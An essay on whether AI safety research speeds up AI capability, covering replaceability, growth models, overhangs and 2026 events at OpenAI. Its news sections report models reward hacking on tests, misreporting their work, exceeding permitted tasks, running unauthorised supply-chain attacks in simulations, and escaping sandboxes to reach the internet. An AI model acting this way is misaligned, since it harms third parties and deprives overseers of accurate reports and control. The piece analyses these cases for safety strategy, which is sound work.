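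AI products on sale differ greatly in how often they reward hack. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports tests by the startup Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. Twenty-five scenarios may not represent ordinary use, but such large differences would be hard to explain if customers always noticed the cheating and companies could always fix it at a profit. Some companies may lack the method, find it too expensive, or have customers who don't notice or don't mind.

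### "Business alignment"

Critics use the phrase "business alignment" for training that makes a model do what paying customers want. They argue that this training mostly makes the model more competent, and their main basis is Hendrycks and Mazeika's point that users prefer smarter models. Suppose customers compare 100 pairs of answers. In 90 pairs they choose the answer that does the job better, and in the other ten they choose the more honest or more careful one. A model trained on these choices learns something about honesty but mostly learns how to do the job, and the company can still truthfully call it better aligned with its customers' preferences.

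Recent products give the criticism some support. OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra as producing slides, documents and spreadsheets that follow directions more closely and "read less like AI", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But according to the model's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting on its work.

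Customers value some kinds of safety. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* advertises improved alignment alongside coding and computer use. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Terra, a cheaper model, is more likely than its predecessor to stay within its task and be honest about obstacles. OpenAI suggests using Terra to enter invoices into accounting software, among other things. A customer who does this will soon want to know why an invoice is missing, and so will value a model that is honest about obstacles.

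Pleasing customers can therefore sometimes make a model safer, but the criticism is right about faults that customers can't see or don't suffer from. If a model gives a false but convincing account of its work, a customer may rate it highly, and training on that rating will reward the deception. If an agent does its customer's work by breaking into another company's computers, the harm falls on that company rather than the customer.

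### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "there's a trade-off" with anything to do with safety and alignment.

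This case involved an alignment tax, meaning that making the model safer would make it less useful. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that stops at every obstacle to ask permission is safer, but it may get nothing done if a customer leaves it working overnight.

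A model that exceeds its permission can also harm other people. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks, with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

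Suppose researchers had found a technique in September that fixed both faults. OpenAI would have had good reason to adopt it, and it would have made the model safer while also letting OpenAI release a more capable product. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* cites the *Journal*'s view that misbehaving agents could slow the industry's progress. If so, fixing the misbehavior would speed that progress up.

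Later events suggest a limit to that effect. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so a technique that let the October launch go ahead would have put a better flagship on sale about two and a half to seven weeks sooner. In the toy model from earlier, with 100 units of safety work a year, bringing dangerous AI forward by seven weeks would lose about 13 units. The real loss would probably have been much smaller, because OpenAI kept refining the underlying model after cancelling the launch. If dangerous AI had arrived sooner by only a tenth of that time, the loss would be 1.3 units, and a real cure for deception and overreach would surely be worth more than that. However, the dates don't show how much of the delay the two faults caused, because OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems. Bloomberg reports that it resumed training only after cutting off those systems'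 internet access.

It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the faults. It published a comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't show how much better GPT-6.2 is than the version OpenAI cancelled. But omitting known obstacles is similar to the poor reporting that led OpenAI to hold that version back, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on this measure than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. The same system card rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, making it the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to make the model good enough to release, but a weaker one to keep improving its honesty after that.

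Usefulness is therefore fairly good evidence that developers will adopt a technique, but poor evidence of how much it will speed up AI. That depends on how large a barrier the technique removes and how soon somebody else would have removed it. Usefulness also doesn't show whether the technique reduces the dangers that matter most. To judge that, it helps to ask who would notice if the technique stopped working. If an agent left invoices unfinished, customers would soon complain and the company would pay to fix it. But they might never learn that the agent had hidden what it did or harmed somebody else along the way. Safety researchers can add more to what the company would have done for profit by working on these less visible problems.

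## What would have happened without the research

Finding out what safety researchers add to a company's own efforts requires comparing the actual world with one in which they did something else. A technique's counterfactual effect is the difference between these two worlds after other people have reacted. It is easy to confuse with the technique's marginal effect, which is what the technique adds if everyone else's work stays the same.

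Suppose a research group publishes a training method that prevents 100 harmful incidents a month, and developers use it for five years. The method prevents 6,000 incidents in that time. If another group would have published the same method six months later, the first group's counterfactual effect is only 600 prevented incidents, because the other 5,400 would have been prevented anyway. If the method also makes chatbots better at programming, the first group brought that improvement forward by six months too.

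Other people's reactions can also make the counterfactual effect larger than the marginal one. If the method's success persuades ten other companies to invest in similar work, a world without the method would also lack their investment. A group will underestimate its influence if it considers the rivals who would have replaced it but not those it will inspire.

### The replaceability argument

Researchers whose safety work has a capability externality often defend it by saying that somebody else would soon have made the same capability gain. Christiano says this about RLHF. He accepts that it became more important commercially as time went on, but thinks it also became more certain that other people would develop it. (His estimate of how much his own early work sped up AI is a few days, while Oliver Habryka, a critic, thinks ChatGPT's release brought AGI forward by months.)

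His more general argument is the earlier estimate that safety researchers, at a tenth of the field, would speed up progress by less than 1%. He assumes that adding 10% more people to capability research would speed it up by only about 3%, partly because researchers are replaceable, and two who would have made the same discovery add little more than one. He then assumes that safety researchers have a smaller effect because they aren't trying to advance capability. For their effect to be below 1%, their work has to be less than a third as effective at advancing capability as work aimed at it.

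Christiano gave a fuller version in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023), an essay by staff at the AI company Conjecture. He multiplied three numbers:

harm ÷ benefit = *A* × *B* × *C*

*A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which he put at 1% to 10%. *B* is how much their work advances capability, compared with what they would achieve by working on capability directly. He guessed 10%. *C* is the harm of speeding up capability by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, and he guessed 10. The harm then comes to 1% to 10% of the benefit.

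His opponents mostly dispute *B*. With *C* kept at 10, the harm as a share of the benefit is:

| How much safety work advances capability (*B*) | If 1% of researchers work on safety | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as much as capability work | 1% | 10% |
| As much as capability work | 10% | 100% |
| Ten times as much | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano says many people in AI safety seem to believe the middle row, or even the bottom row for good alignment research. He agrees that if the bottom row were correct, capability externalities would be a major consideration in choosing projects. His own final estimate is close to 1%, because he thinks capability research accounts for less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer. The rest includes better hardware, experience with products and the training of new researchers.

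The case for a higher *B* is that people worried about AI have unusual ideas. One of Christiano's critics argues that few others try to picture what an AGI would be like, or look for designs more interesting than a bigger version of the current one. The critic's main example is Christiano's early work on human feedback. Christiano replies that the field overrates clever ideas and underrates spending money on larger models. He thinks that where safety-minded people did speed up AI, it was mostly by helping to train GPT-3, which they knew would be a big capability advance. Another contributor thinks they also sped it up by helping to found several companies that set out to build AGI.

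Christiano is right to leave GPT-3 and the founding of a company out of *B*, because neither is a side effect of a safety technique. But they show how much a few unusual projects can matter. An average over thousands of researchers can be small even if one technique had a large effect.

### Whether small gains compound

Conjecture's staff reject the replaceability argument partly because they think research is less competitive than the argument assumes. Few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to anyone else for some time.

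They also argue that a capability gain can do lasting harm even if others would have made it later. Progress often looks exponential until a line of research is exhausted, so a slight increase early on makes a large difference later. They illustrate this with two rising curves, which show the first lethal AGI arriving much sooner after what they call a slight increase in progress.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, replied that the increase in the graph is large rather than slight. It brings catastrophe forward by between a third and a half of the time remaining, so it equals the progress everyone else combined would make in that time. He suggested that a researcher might have such an effect by finding a way to get GPT-3's performance from the computation used for GPT-2.

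Shah asked for equations, and offered the usual one for exponential growth:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

If capability doubles every year, its growth rate *k* is ln 2, or about 0.69. A discovery that raises capability by 2% then puts the field ahead by ln(1.02)/*k*, which is 0.029 years or about 10 days. After ten years, the gap between capability with and without the discovery is about a thousand times larger, but capability itself has grown by the same factor, so the field still reaches every threshold about 10 days early.

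If somebody else would have made the same discovery a year later, the world without the research also gets the 2% then, and the two curves become identical. Any threshold the field reaches during that year comes about 10 days early, and later ones come when they would have anyway.

Conjecture's staff replied with an example about money. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of extra investment in AI, and that money compounds at 20% a year, it will grow to $12.4 billion after ten years. But if total investment starts at $100 billion and grows at the same rate, it will reach $619 billion without the discovery and about $632 billion with it. The extra money is still 2% of the total, and investment is still about 40 days ahead of where it would have been. Shah also questioned why the discovery would be worth only $2 billion if somebody made it ten years later. If it always adds 2%, it would then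 add $12.4 billion at once, and total investment would be the same in both cases.

So if growth is exponential, Shah is right that we only need to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. Another commenter, who had been sympathetic to the compounding argument, accepted that the essay's graph was not evidence for it, but suggested that the argument might hold if growth were hyperbolic.

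### Hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth, the time capability takes to double stays the same. In hyperbolic growth it gets shorter, as it might if AI systems did AI research and better systems did it faster. A simple version is

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*²

Suppose *C* is 1 today and *k* is 0.1 a year. Then 1/*C* starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a year, so after 10 years it reaches zero and capability becomes infinite. No real system can become infinitely capable, but the blow-up date is a useful marker for when progress would become extremely fast.

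If somebody makes a 2% discovery today, *C* rises to 1.02 and 1/*C* falls to 0.9804, so the blow-up comes after 9.804 years. If nobody makes the discovery until a year from now, 1/*C* will have fallen to 0.9, and the discovery lowers it to 0.8824. The blow-up comes 8.824 years after that, or 9.824 years from today. Making the discovery a year early therefore brings the blow-up forward by about 0.02 years, or about 7 days. During that year, capability is 2% higher, so its proportional growth rate is also about 2% higher, which saves about 2% of a year.

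The same calculation works for larger discoveries. This table shows how much sooner dangerous AI arrives under the two growth laws, assuming that it arrives after any rival would have made the discovery:

| Discovery | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% gain that nobody else would make | 10 days | 72 days |
| 2% gain that others would make a year later | 0 | 7 days |
| Doubling that nobody else would make | 1 year | 5 years |
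| Doubling that others would make two years later | 0 | 1 year |

Whether a replaceable discovery has a lasting effect on timing therefore depends on the growth law. Conjecture's staff could be right that early gains have a permanent effect, although the exponential curve they drew doesn't support this. But the effect is small if the discovery is small or if others would soon have made it. Even with hyperbolic growth, a 2% discovery loses nine-tenths of its effect if a rival would have made it a year later. To cause anything like the disaster in the essay's graph, a safety technique would have to double capability or be one that others wouldn't have discovered for many years.

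Unpublished work by AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology, gives a little evidence about which law fits. A researcher there described it in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. The group compared two crude models of progress. In one, progress follows a trend that depends only on time, so an unusually large advance today is little help in predicting where the technology will be later. In the other, advances of random size come at random times, so after a large advance the technology reaches every later level sooner. In data on AI and other technologies, large advances seemed to have no effect on the proportional rate of progress afterwards.

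That result counts against hyperbolic growth, in which progress should speed up after a large advance. It also counts somewhat against replaceability. If other people would have made the advance later anyway, progress should be slower than usual around that time, because the advance has already been made. But the researcher stressed that the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and that nobody had done rigorous statistics on it. A slowdown spread over several years would be hard to detect in such data. Most of the trends were also exponential, and came from times when people did nearly all the research. If AI systems take over much of that work, growth could become closer to hyperbolic, unless a shortage of computing hardware holds it back.

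### How soon others find the same method

The time until a rival makes the same discovery matters under both growth laws, and people disagree about it even in hindsight. One disputed case is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Conjecture's staff say that a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model, knew the trick a few years before it spread widely. They think this delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied that the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it. He added that people inside AI companies had discussed the idea many times, since it is an obvious thing to try on math problems.

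A method may go unused for a few years because developers don't know about it or because their models are too weak for it to matter. To tell which, one would need to find a developer that had a strong enough model during those years but didn't try the method. Without such a case, the delay is poor evidence that publicising the method would have sped anything up.

Reasoning models are a more recent example. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, announced comparable models within days of each other and published papers on how they had trained them. People could have learned the general recipe from either paper, so neither made much difference to how soon the recipe became public. DeepSeek had a larger counterfactual effect in another respect, because it also let anyone download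 its model.

The four months between September and January measure how fast companies can copy a method, not how fast they would have found it alone. Both companies knew from o1 that long reasoning worked, and knowing that an approach works is a large part of finding it. One online forum contributor reports hearing from a credible source that OpenAI kept the improvements behind o1 to itself for a while before releasing it. According to this account, OpenAI employees believed the other leading companies had already worked out something similar, but those companies were well behind, so the release advanced their capability much more than OpenAI had expected.

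The account is second-hand and concerns a capability advance rather than a safety technique. But if it is accurate, even people at a leading company badly overestimated how replaceable their work was, which made releasing it look harmless. Fast copying makes this mistake easier, because when rivals catch up within months of a release, it is natural to conclude that they would have got there anyway.

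### Small accelerations that add up

Conjecture's staff have another objection to replaceability. If every alignment researcher dismisses their own contribution to capability as too small to matter, the contributions will quickly add up. For example, if 200 researchers each bring dangerous AI forward by one day, together they bring it forward by more than six months.

The researchers' contributions to safety add up too. If each researcher does enough good to outweigh a day's acceleration, then 200 of them will normally outweigh 200 days. (An exception would be a fixed deadline, as in Soares's argument about serial research, where the last few days may do most of the harm.) So the objection applies to researchers who count their own day of acceleration as zero, but not to those who include it and find that the benefit is larger. It also doesn't apply to Christiano's estimate, which starts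 with the combined effect of all safety researchers.

The objection is stronger when the people who would replace a safety researcher are other safety researchers. Suppose three safety groups would discover the same method in January, May and September if nobody published it first, and the first company with no interest in safety would discover it two years after the January group. The January group publishes, and can truthfully say that it made only four months' difference, because another group would have published in May. The other two groups made no difference, since the method was already public. Their individual effects add up to four months, but if all three had kept quiet, the method would have appeared 24 months later than it did.

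The January group should use the four-month figure if it can't influence the other groups. A funder that supports all three groups should use 24 months, and so should the groups themselves if they can agree on a policy. Anyone who claims that "somebody else would have done it" should therefore say who. The claim is a good defence if that somebody is a commercial laboratory that no safety researcher could persuade, but a poor one if it is a colleague using the same excuse.

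Conjecture's staff also point out that any one group can advance capability without the agreement of the others, so publication tends to depend on whoever is least worried. If five groups have the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In practice the errors may not be independent, because all the groups can gain money, prestige and publications from capability research. Conjecture's staff therefore want an overwhelming case before anyone deliberately advances capability for the sake of alignment.

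Shah doubts that alignment researchers are biased in this way. At the two places he had worked on alignment, he felt more pressure in the opposite direction, and he expects that many of his colleagues would be uncomfortable about contributing to a danger they were trying to prevent. He also notes that people who appeal to replaceability are claiming only that a side effect is small, so they couldn't use it to justify a project whose only purpose was to advance capability. That is a fair reply to the demand for an overwhelming case, but there is still a risk when each group decides alone. If five unbiased groups each had a 20% chance of misjudging a dangerous result, at least one would publish it about two times in three.

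### Obscure and mainstream research

Replaceability also depends on how unusual the research is. When one group makes an advance in a popular area, another group is likely to have the same idea within a few months or years. Soares, who favours theoretical work that few people do, acknowledges that such work is unlikely to affect capability at all, but that if it does, it could speed up AI a lot, because nobody else was about to find the same thing.

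Suppose a mainstream project has a 50% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by a week, and an obscure one has a 1% chance of bringing it forward by a year. On average, the mainstream project brings it forward by 3.5 days and the obscure one by about 3.7 days. A researcher who looked only at the most likely outcome would think the obscure project was harmless.

The two projects differ more in how much secrecy could reduce the danger. If the obscure project produces an alarming result, keeping it secret could prevent nearly all the harm, since no rival is close behind. A team that recognised and withheld such results four times out of five would reduce the average acceleration from 3.7 days to about 0.7. Secrecy would prevent much less harm from the mainstream project, because somebody else will publish soon. Soares expects theorists to be more careful than most about publishing such results,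 but he wants researchers of both kinds to think before they publish anything that might speed up AI.

### Discounting the safety benefit

Someone who uses replaceability to excuse a capability externality has to apply it to the safety benefit as well. The first technique in the toy model had a net gain of 20 units (30 added and 10 lost). If other people would have produced five-sixths of both effects anyway, the technique adds only 5 units and loses 1.7, for a net gain of 3.3. If it had added 10 units and lost 30, the same discount would turn a net loss of 20 into a net loss of 3.3. Replaceability that applies equally to both effects shrinks the net effect but can't turn a loss into a gain.

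A technique that improves both safety and capability can help safety more if its capability gain is easier to replace than its safety gain. Suppose a training method makes a model both better at programming and more honest about its mistakes. Companies want better programming, so somebody would have found another way to get it within three months. Few people were working on this kind of honesty, so it would have taken them three years. The research therefore brought the capability gain forward by three months and the safety gain by three years. If those times were reversed, the method would deserve suspicion even if its two immediate effects were the same size. So it helps to estimate how long each gain would have taken without the research, rather than asking whether somebody else would have invented the technique.

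Publishing a technique that others would soon have developed can also have a hidden downside, because it frees those people to do something else. If a company would have assigned ten engineers to the problem for six months, it now has five years of engineering labour to use on another project, which might be a faster model. If the people freed are safety researchers, they can start earlier on a problem that nobody has solved.

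## Whether earlier capability gains can reduce risk: the overhang argument

If others would soon have made the same capability gain, a safety researcher who makes it first does little harm. Some people go further and argue that making it first can reduce risk by shrinking the overhang, the stock of unused hardware, methods or model ability that could later turn into capability all at once. In their view, a technique that uses up part of this stock speeds up AI now but leaves less for a sudden jump later, when it would be more dangerous.

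### Hardware, algorithms and elicitation

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* gives the term's original meaning: enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody writes the software. As soon as there is one such system, there are probably a great many. If the software came first, while the hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for a time. *Measuring hardware overhang* uses chess as a test case because chess programs go back to 1956 and ratings make a player's strength easy to measure. A modern chess program plays far better on a 1990s computer than the programs of the 1990s did, so the hardware could support stronger play before anyone knew how to write the better program.

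More recent writers often use "overhang" to refer to hardware for training. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computation for training. Suppose a law freezes the size of training runs for three years while chips get four times cheaper. When the law lapses, a company can train with four times as much computation for the same money.

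An algorithmic overhang builds up when researchers find better methods but nobody applies them to the largest systems. During the same three years, researchers might learn to train an equally good model with a quarter of the computation, but try this only on small models. The first large training run after the freeze would then have 16 times the effective computation of the last one before it.

An elicitation overhang is ability that a trained model has but that nobody has got it to use. Chain-of-thought prompting revealed one, because the same models did better on maths problems when they wrote out their reasoning. A single worked example revealed another by improving the largest PaLM model's accuracy on the Redefine task. An elicitation overhang can disappear very quickly, because a better prompt or a little extra training may be enough to use it up. It is also the kind of overhang that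 safety techniques such as RLHF are most likely to affect.

### The argument in premises

1. People will release the unused ability sooner or later.
2. The longer they wait, the more abrupt the change will be.
3. Abrupt change is more dangerous than gradual change.
4. Most useful safety work happens with systems close to the dangerous ones, so time is worth more later than it is now.

If all four are true, using up an overhang early gives up some less valuable time now in return for more valuable time later.

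Christiano makes this argument in his defence of RLHF. He says that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI models for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people saw their mistake. He reasons similarly about spending. He would much rather the training runs for AI able to transform society cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company already spending $10 billion will find it harder to increase its spending tenfold.

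Supporters of the third premise point out that a jump gives safety researchers little time to work with the newest models, and everyone else little time to get used to them. Christiano supports the fourth by arguing that reward hacking and deception are easier to study in models that do them. Writing in 2023, he thought most of the safety community's work up to then was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe.

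He claims that slower progress later makes up for much of the loss from faster progress now, though he doesn't conclude that faster progress is good. He finds it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because building chips, training researchers and developing products all take time. The world would then lose a year now and regain half a year later, which breaks even if a later year is worth twice as much as a year now.

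He estimates that the net effect of faster progress changed from positive to negative around GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He thinks that if GPT-3 had existed in 2010, the field might have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but with larger training runs and less room for easy improvement, and the world would have had longer to respond. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, which Conjecture's staff wrote partly to rebut this argument, puts the turning point a little earlier, at about GPT-2. Both sides therefore agree that faster progress once did more good than harm but no longer did by 2023. They disagree mainly about how much of the harm is offset by the later slowdown.

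### Trading an early year for late months

As a hypothetical example, suppose safety researchers produce 20 units of useful work a year in the early period and 200 a year in the late period, when they can study nearly dangerous systems. A new technique uses up an overhang now and shortens the early period by one year, so researchers lose 20 units of work. Without the technique, somebody would use up the overhang during the late period and shorten that period by three months, so researchers would lose 50 units. The technique therefore results in 30 more units of safety work, even though it brings dangerous AI forward by nine months overall.

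Changing any one of these assumptions far enough reverses the result:

| Assumption | Value in the example | The technique does harm if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work per year in the late period | 200 units | below 80 units |
| Late time that the overhang would have removed | 3 months | below about 5 weeks |
| Chance that somebody would have released it abruptly | 100% | below 40% |
| Late time lost because the technique attracts investment | None | above about 8 weeks |
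| Safety work in the early year that the technique removes | 20 units | above 50 units |

Several smaller changes together can also reverse the result. If late work yields 150 units a year, the overhang would have removed two months of it, and the chance of an abrupt release is 70%, then the expected gain is 17.5 units, less than the 20 lost.

The last row shows why the argument gets weaker with time: the year that a technique removes becomes more productive as dangerous AI approaches. A capability gain that this argument justified in 2018 could be a bad trade in 2026, even if neither the gain nor the overhang had changed in size.

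### Objections to using up an overhang

Conjecture's staff object that there is no clear distinction between eliminating an overhang and discovering a new capability. Shah replied that this is the point of the argument, since a new capability has the useful side effect of removing an overhang. He is right that the objection doesn't refute the argument, but it shows how easily people could abuse the argument. Training a bigger model uses up idle chips, and a faster training method uses up ideas that nobody had tried. People could claim the same benefit for almost any capability research, so the claim means little without an estimate of when the overhang would otherwise have disappeared and how suddenly.

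The staff also argue that nobody knows which abilities are safe in which models. They compare each advance made before alignment is solved to rolling a die that is weighted more heavily against us each time. An ability discovered early also goes into every later model. After chain-of-thought prompting became public, they say, companies began training models to reason that way, and the models became much more capable. Christiano doubted in 2023 that such training explained much of the recent progress. The reasoning models released since 2024 have strengthened the staff's point, because companies turned a way of eliciting old abilities into a way of training new ones. But it is unclear whether publicizing the technique early made this happen sooner.

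Another contributor to the discussion imagined a world in which all that remains before AGI is using up an overhang. Using it up faster would clearly be bad, since there would be no later period in which to regain the time. The contributor didn't claim that we live in that world, but a milder version of the problem could easily arise. The technique in the example gains three months of late time, which is impossible if the late period would have lasted only two months.

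Impressive demonstrations also attract investment. Christiano accounts for this when he estimates that a year of progress now brings powerful AI forward by half a year, but his opponents think the effect could be larger. This investment is hard to avoid when reducing an elicitation overhang, because seeing what AI can do stops people from underestimating it and also leads some of them to invest in it.

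AI Impacts notes that safety research could get most of the benefit of more capable models if companies shared them with safety researchers, without releasing them widely. Preparing the rest of society is harder to do in private because it seems to require that many people use the models. Frightening demonstrations might partly substitute for that.

### Two conditions and a button

The same contributor proposed two conditions under which using up an overhang would be obviously good. First, somebody would almost certainly use it up eventually. Second, using it up must not speed up anything beyond the overhang. This means that nobody invests earlier because of the demonstrations, nobody gets new ideas from spending longer with the better models, and the overhang isn't the last barrier to AGI.

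A thought experiment shows what it would take to meet both conditions. Suppose everyone knows that AGI is exactly *X* years away. Pressing a button delivers *X*/2 years of capability research at once. Capability research then stops for *X*/2 years, then continues exactly as it would have without the button.

If *X* is ten, pressing the button produces the models of year five today. They remain the best models until year five, and AGI still arrives in year ten. Suppose that safety work depends only on how capable the models are, and that without the button it would rise steadily from 20 units a year now to 200 in year ten. It would reach 110 a year in year five, for a total of 325 units over the first five years. With the button, it would be 110 a year from the start, for a total of 550. The world would have to absorb five years of progress at once, which is dangerous according to the third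 premise, and would face the risks of those models for longer, but at least the jump would happen while models are less capable.

No real technique comes with a guaranteed five-year halt. The contributor concluded that it is prudent not to use up the overhang when people can't be certain of the two conditions. Shah asked for an argument for such a strong presumption, and the contributor retreated to a weaker version. Shah's challenge was fair, because the conditions describe when using up an overhang is *obviously* good, and many worthwhile things aren't obviously good. In the numerical example, the technique still helps if the chance of an abrupt release is only 60%, or if the technique attracts enough investment to remove a month of late time. The conditions are more useful as a list of things to estimate than as a test that a technique must pass.

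### Overhangs in other technologies

The second premise depends on delayed technologies catching up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for such cases and found no good example. A good example would show a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back to the old trend, driven by inputs that had kept improving during the pause.

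The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and little more was made until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for the next two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause. Few people had put much money into the record, so in a more important technology, people might have adopted a comparable advance sooner.

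Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but their pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three improvements at once. The pause during America's prohibition of alcohol, from 1920 to 1933, had an outside cause. Industry improved greatly in those years, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In a forum discussion under the same title, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, someone suggested the US navy between the world wars as a possible partial case. But other great powers' navies didn't follow the pattern, and the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

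AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Scientists paused experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and strict guidelines replaced the pause a year later. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, talented people. Finally, it reduces demand for the technology's inputs. AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so chips would probably improve more slowly if AI development stopped.

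A reader of the article on the AI Impacts blog replied that AI may differ from most technologies. Most are held up by a lack of research into the technology itself, and a pause stops that research. AI may instead be held up by a lack of computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. But a company may not be able to use cheap chips well. *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a very large training run goes better if the company did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Revenue, user data and AI tools also help a company make its next model, and a pause would leave it with less of each.

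The historical evidence is more useful for judging a ban on AI development than for judging a decision to withhold one technique. If safety researchers had avoided RLHF, nobody would have stopped buying chips or left the field, so most of the reasons for slow recovery wouldn't have applied. Even so, withholding it might not have created an overhang. *Cruxes for overhang* says that slowing the spread of ideas clearly doesn't create one, presumably because companies can't suddenly use an idea they don't have. Christiano thinks RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting are exceptions, because they are fairly obvious and quick to apply, so companies would soon have fixed the omission. His argument is stronger for more obvious techniques, but those would probably not have stayed unused for long, which would have given an overhang little time to grow.

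### Computing power and elicitation in 2026

Companies now use far more hardware to train their largest models. One reader of *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra, its largest training run so far. A company that already trains on this scale has less room for a sudden tenfold increase, so the training overhang is probably smaller than it would have been if spending had stayed low.

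The hardware overhang in the original sense may meanwhile be growing. The same reader estimated that GPT-4 could run on about eight GPUs, so the roughly 10,000 GPUs that trained it could have run 1,250 copies. By the reader's rule of thumb, a model three times as large needs nine times as much computation to train but only three times as much to run. Training the larger model in the same time would take 90,000 GPUs, enough to run 3,750 copies. Using up the training overhang can therefore increase how many copies could start work as soon as a dangerous model exists.

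Elicitation can still reveal surprising abilities. In September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Since OpenAI had paused its most advanced training, the agents were presumably using abilities they already had. The exercise let OpenAI repair the flaws before anyone exploited them through the same routes. Supporters of early elicitation hope for this benefit, and OpenAI got it from a private test, without first selling a more capable product.

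### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's September pause, its second that year, lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. The first pause followed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, and continued to hold back some smaller experiments after that.

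Unlike the bans in the historical study, these were voluntary pauses by one company. OpenAI ended them within weeks, whereas governments often extend a ban or replace it with permanent rules. Investors didn't lose interest either. In November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If pauses create overhangs at all, pauses like these should allow a quick recovery.

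There is little sign of a sudden jump afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra came out later than OpenAI had planned to release the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of each other that month, but releases by three competitors at once are poor evidence that one of them was catching up after its own pauses.

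The pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, were also too short to test the argument properly. If the computation available for training grew fourfold a year, it would grow by only about 10% in that time, far too little to noticeably affect release dates. OpenAI had also stopped only part of its work. It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, both during the second pause, so customers and investors continued to see progress.

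The pauses bear more on the fourth premise, that safety work is worth more when dangerous systems are close. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first, and its agents could test those environments thoroughly only because they were good at attacking computers. Weaker agents might have found nothing and given OpenAI false confidence. The repairs still need checking. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year but hadn't verified the company's fixes for them.

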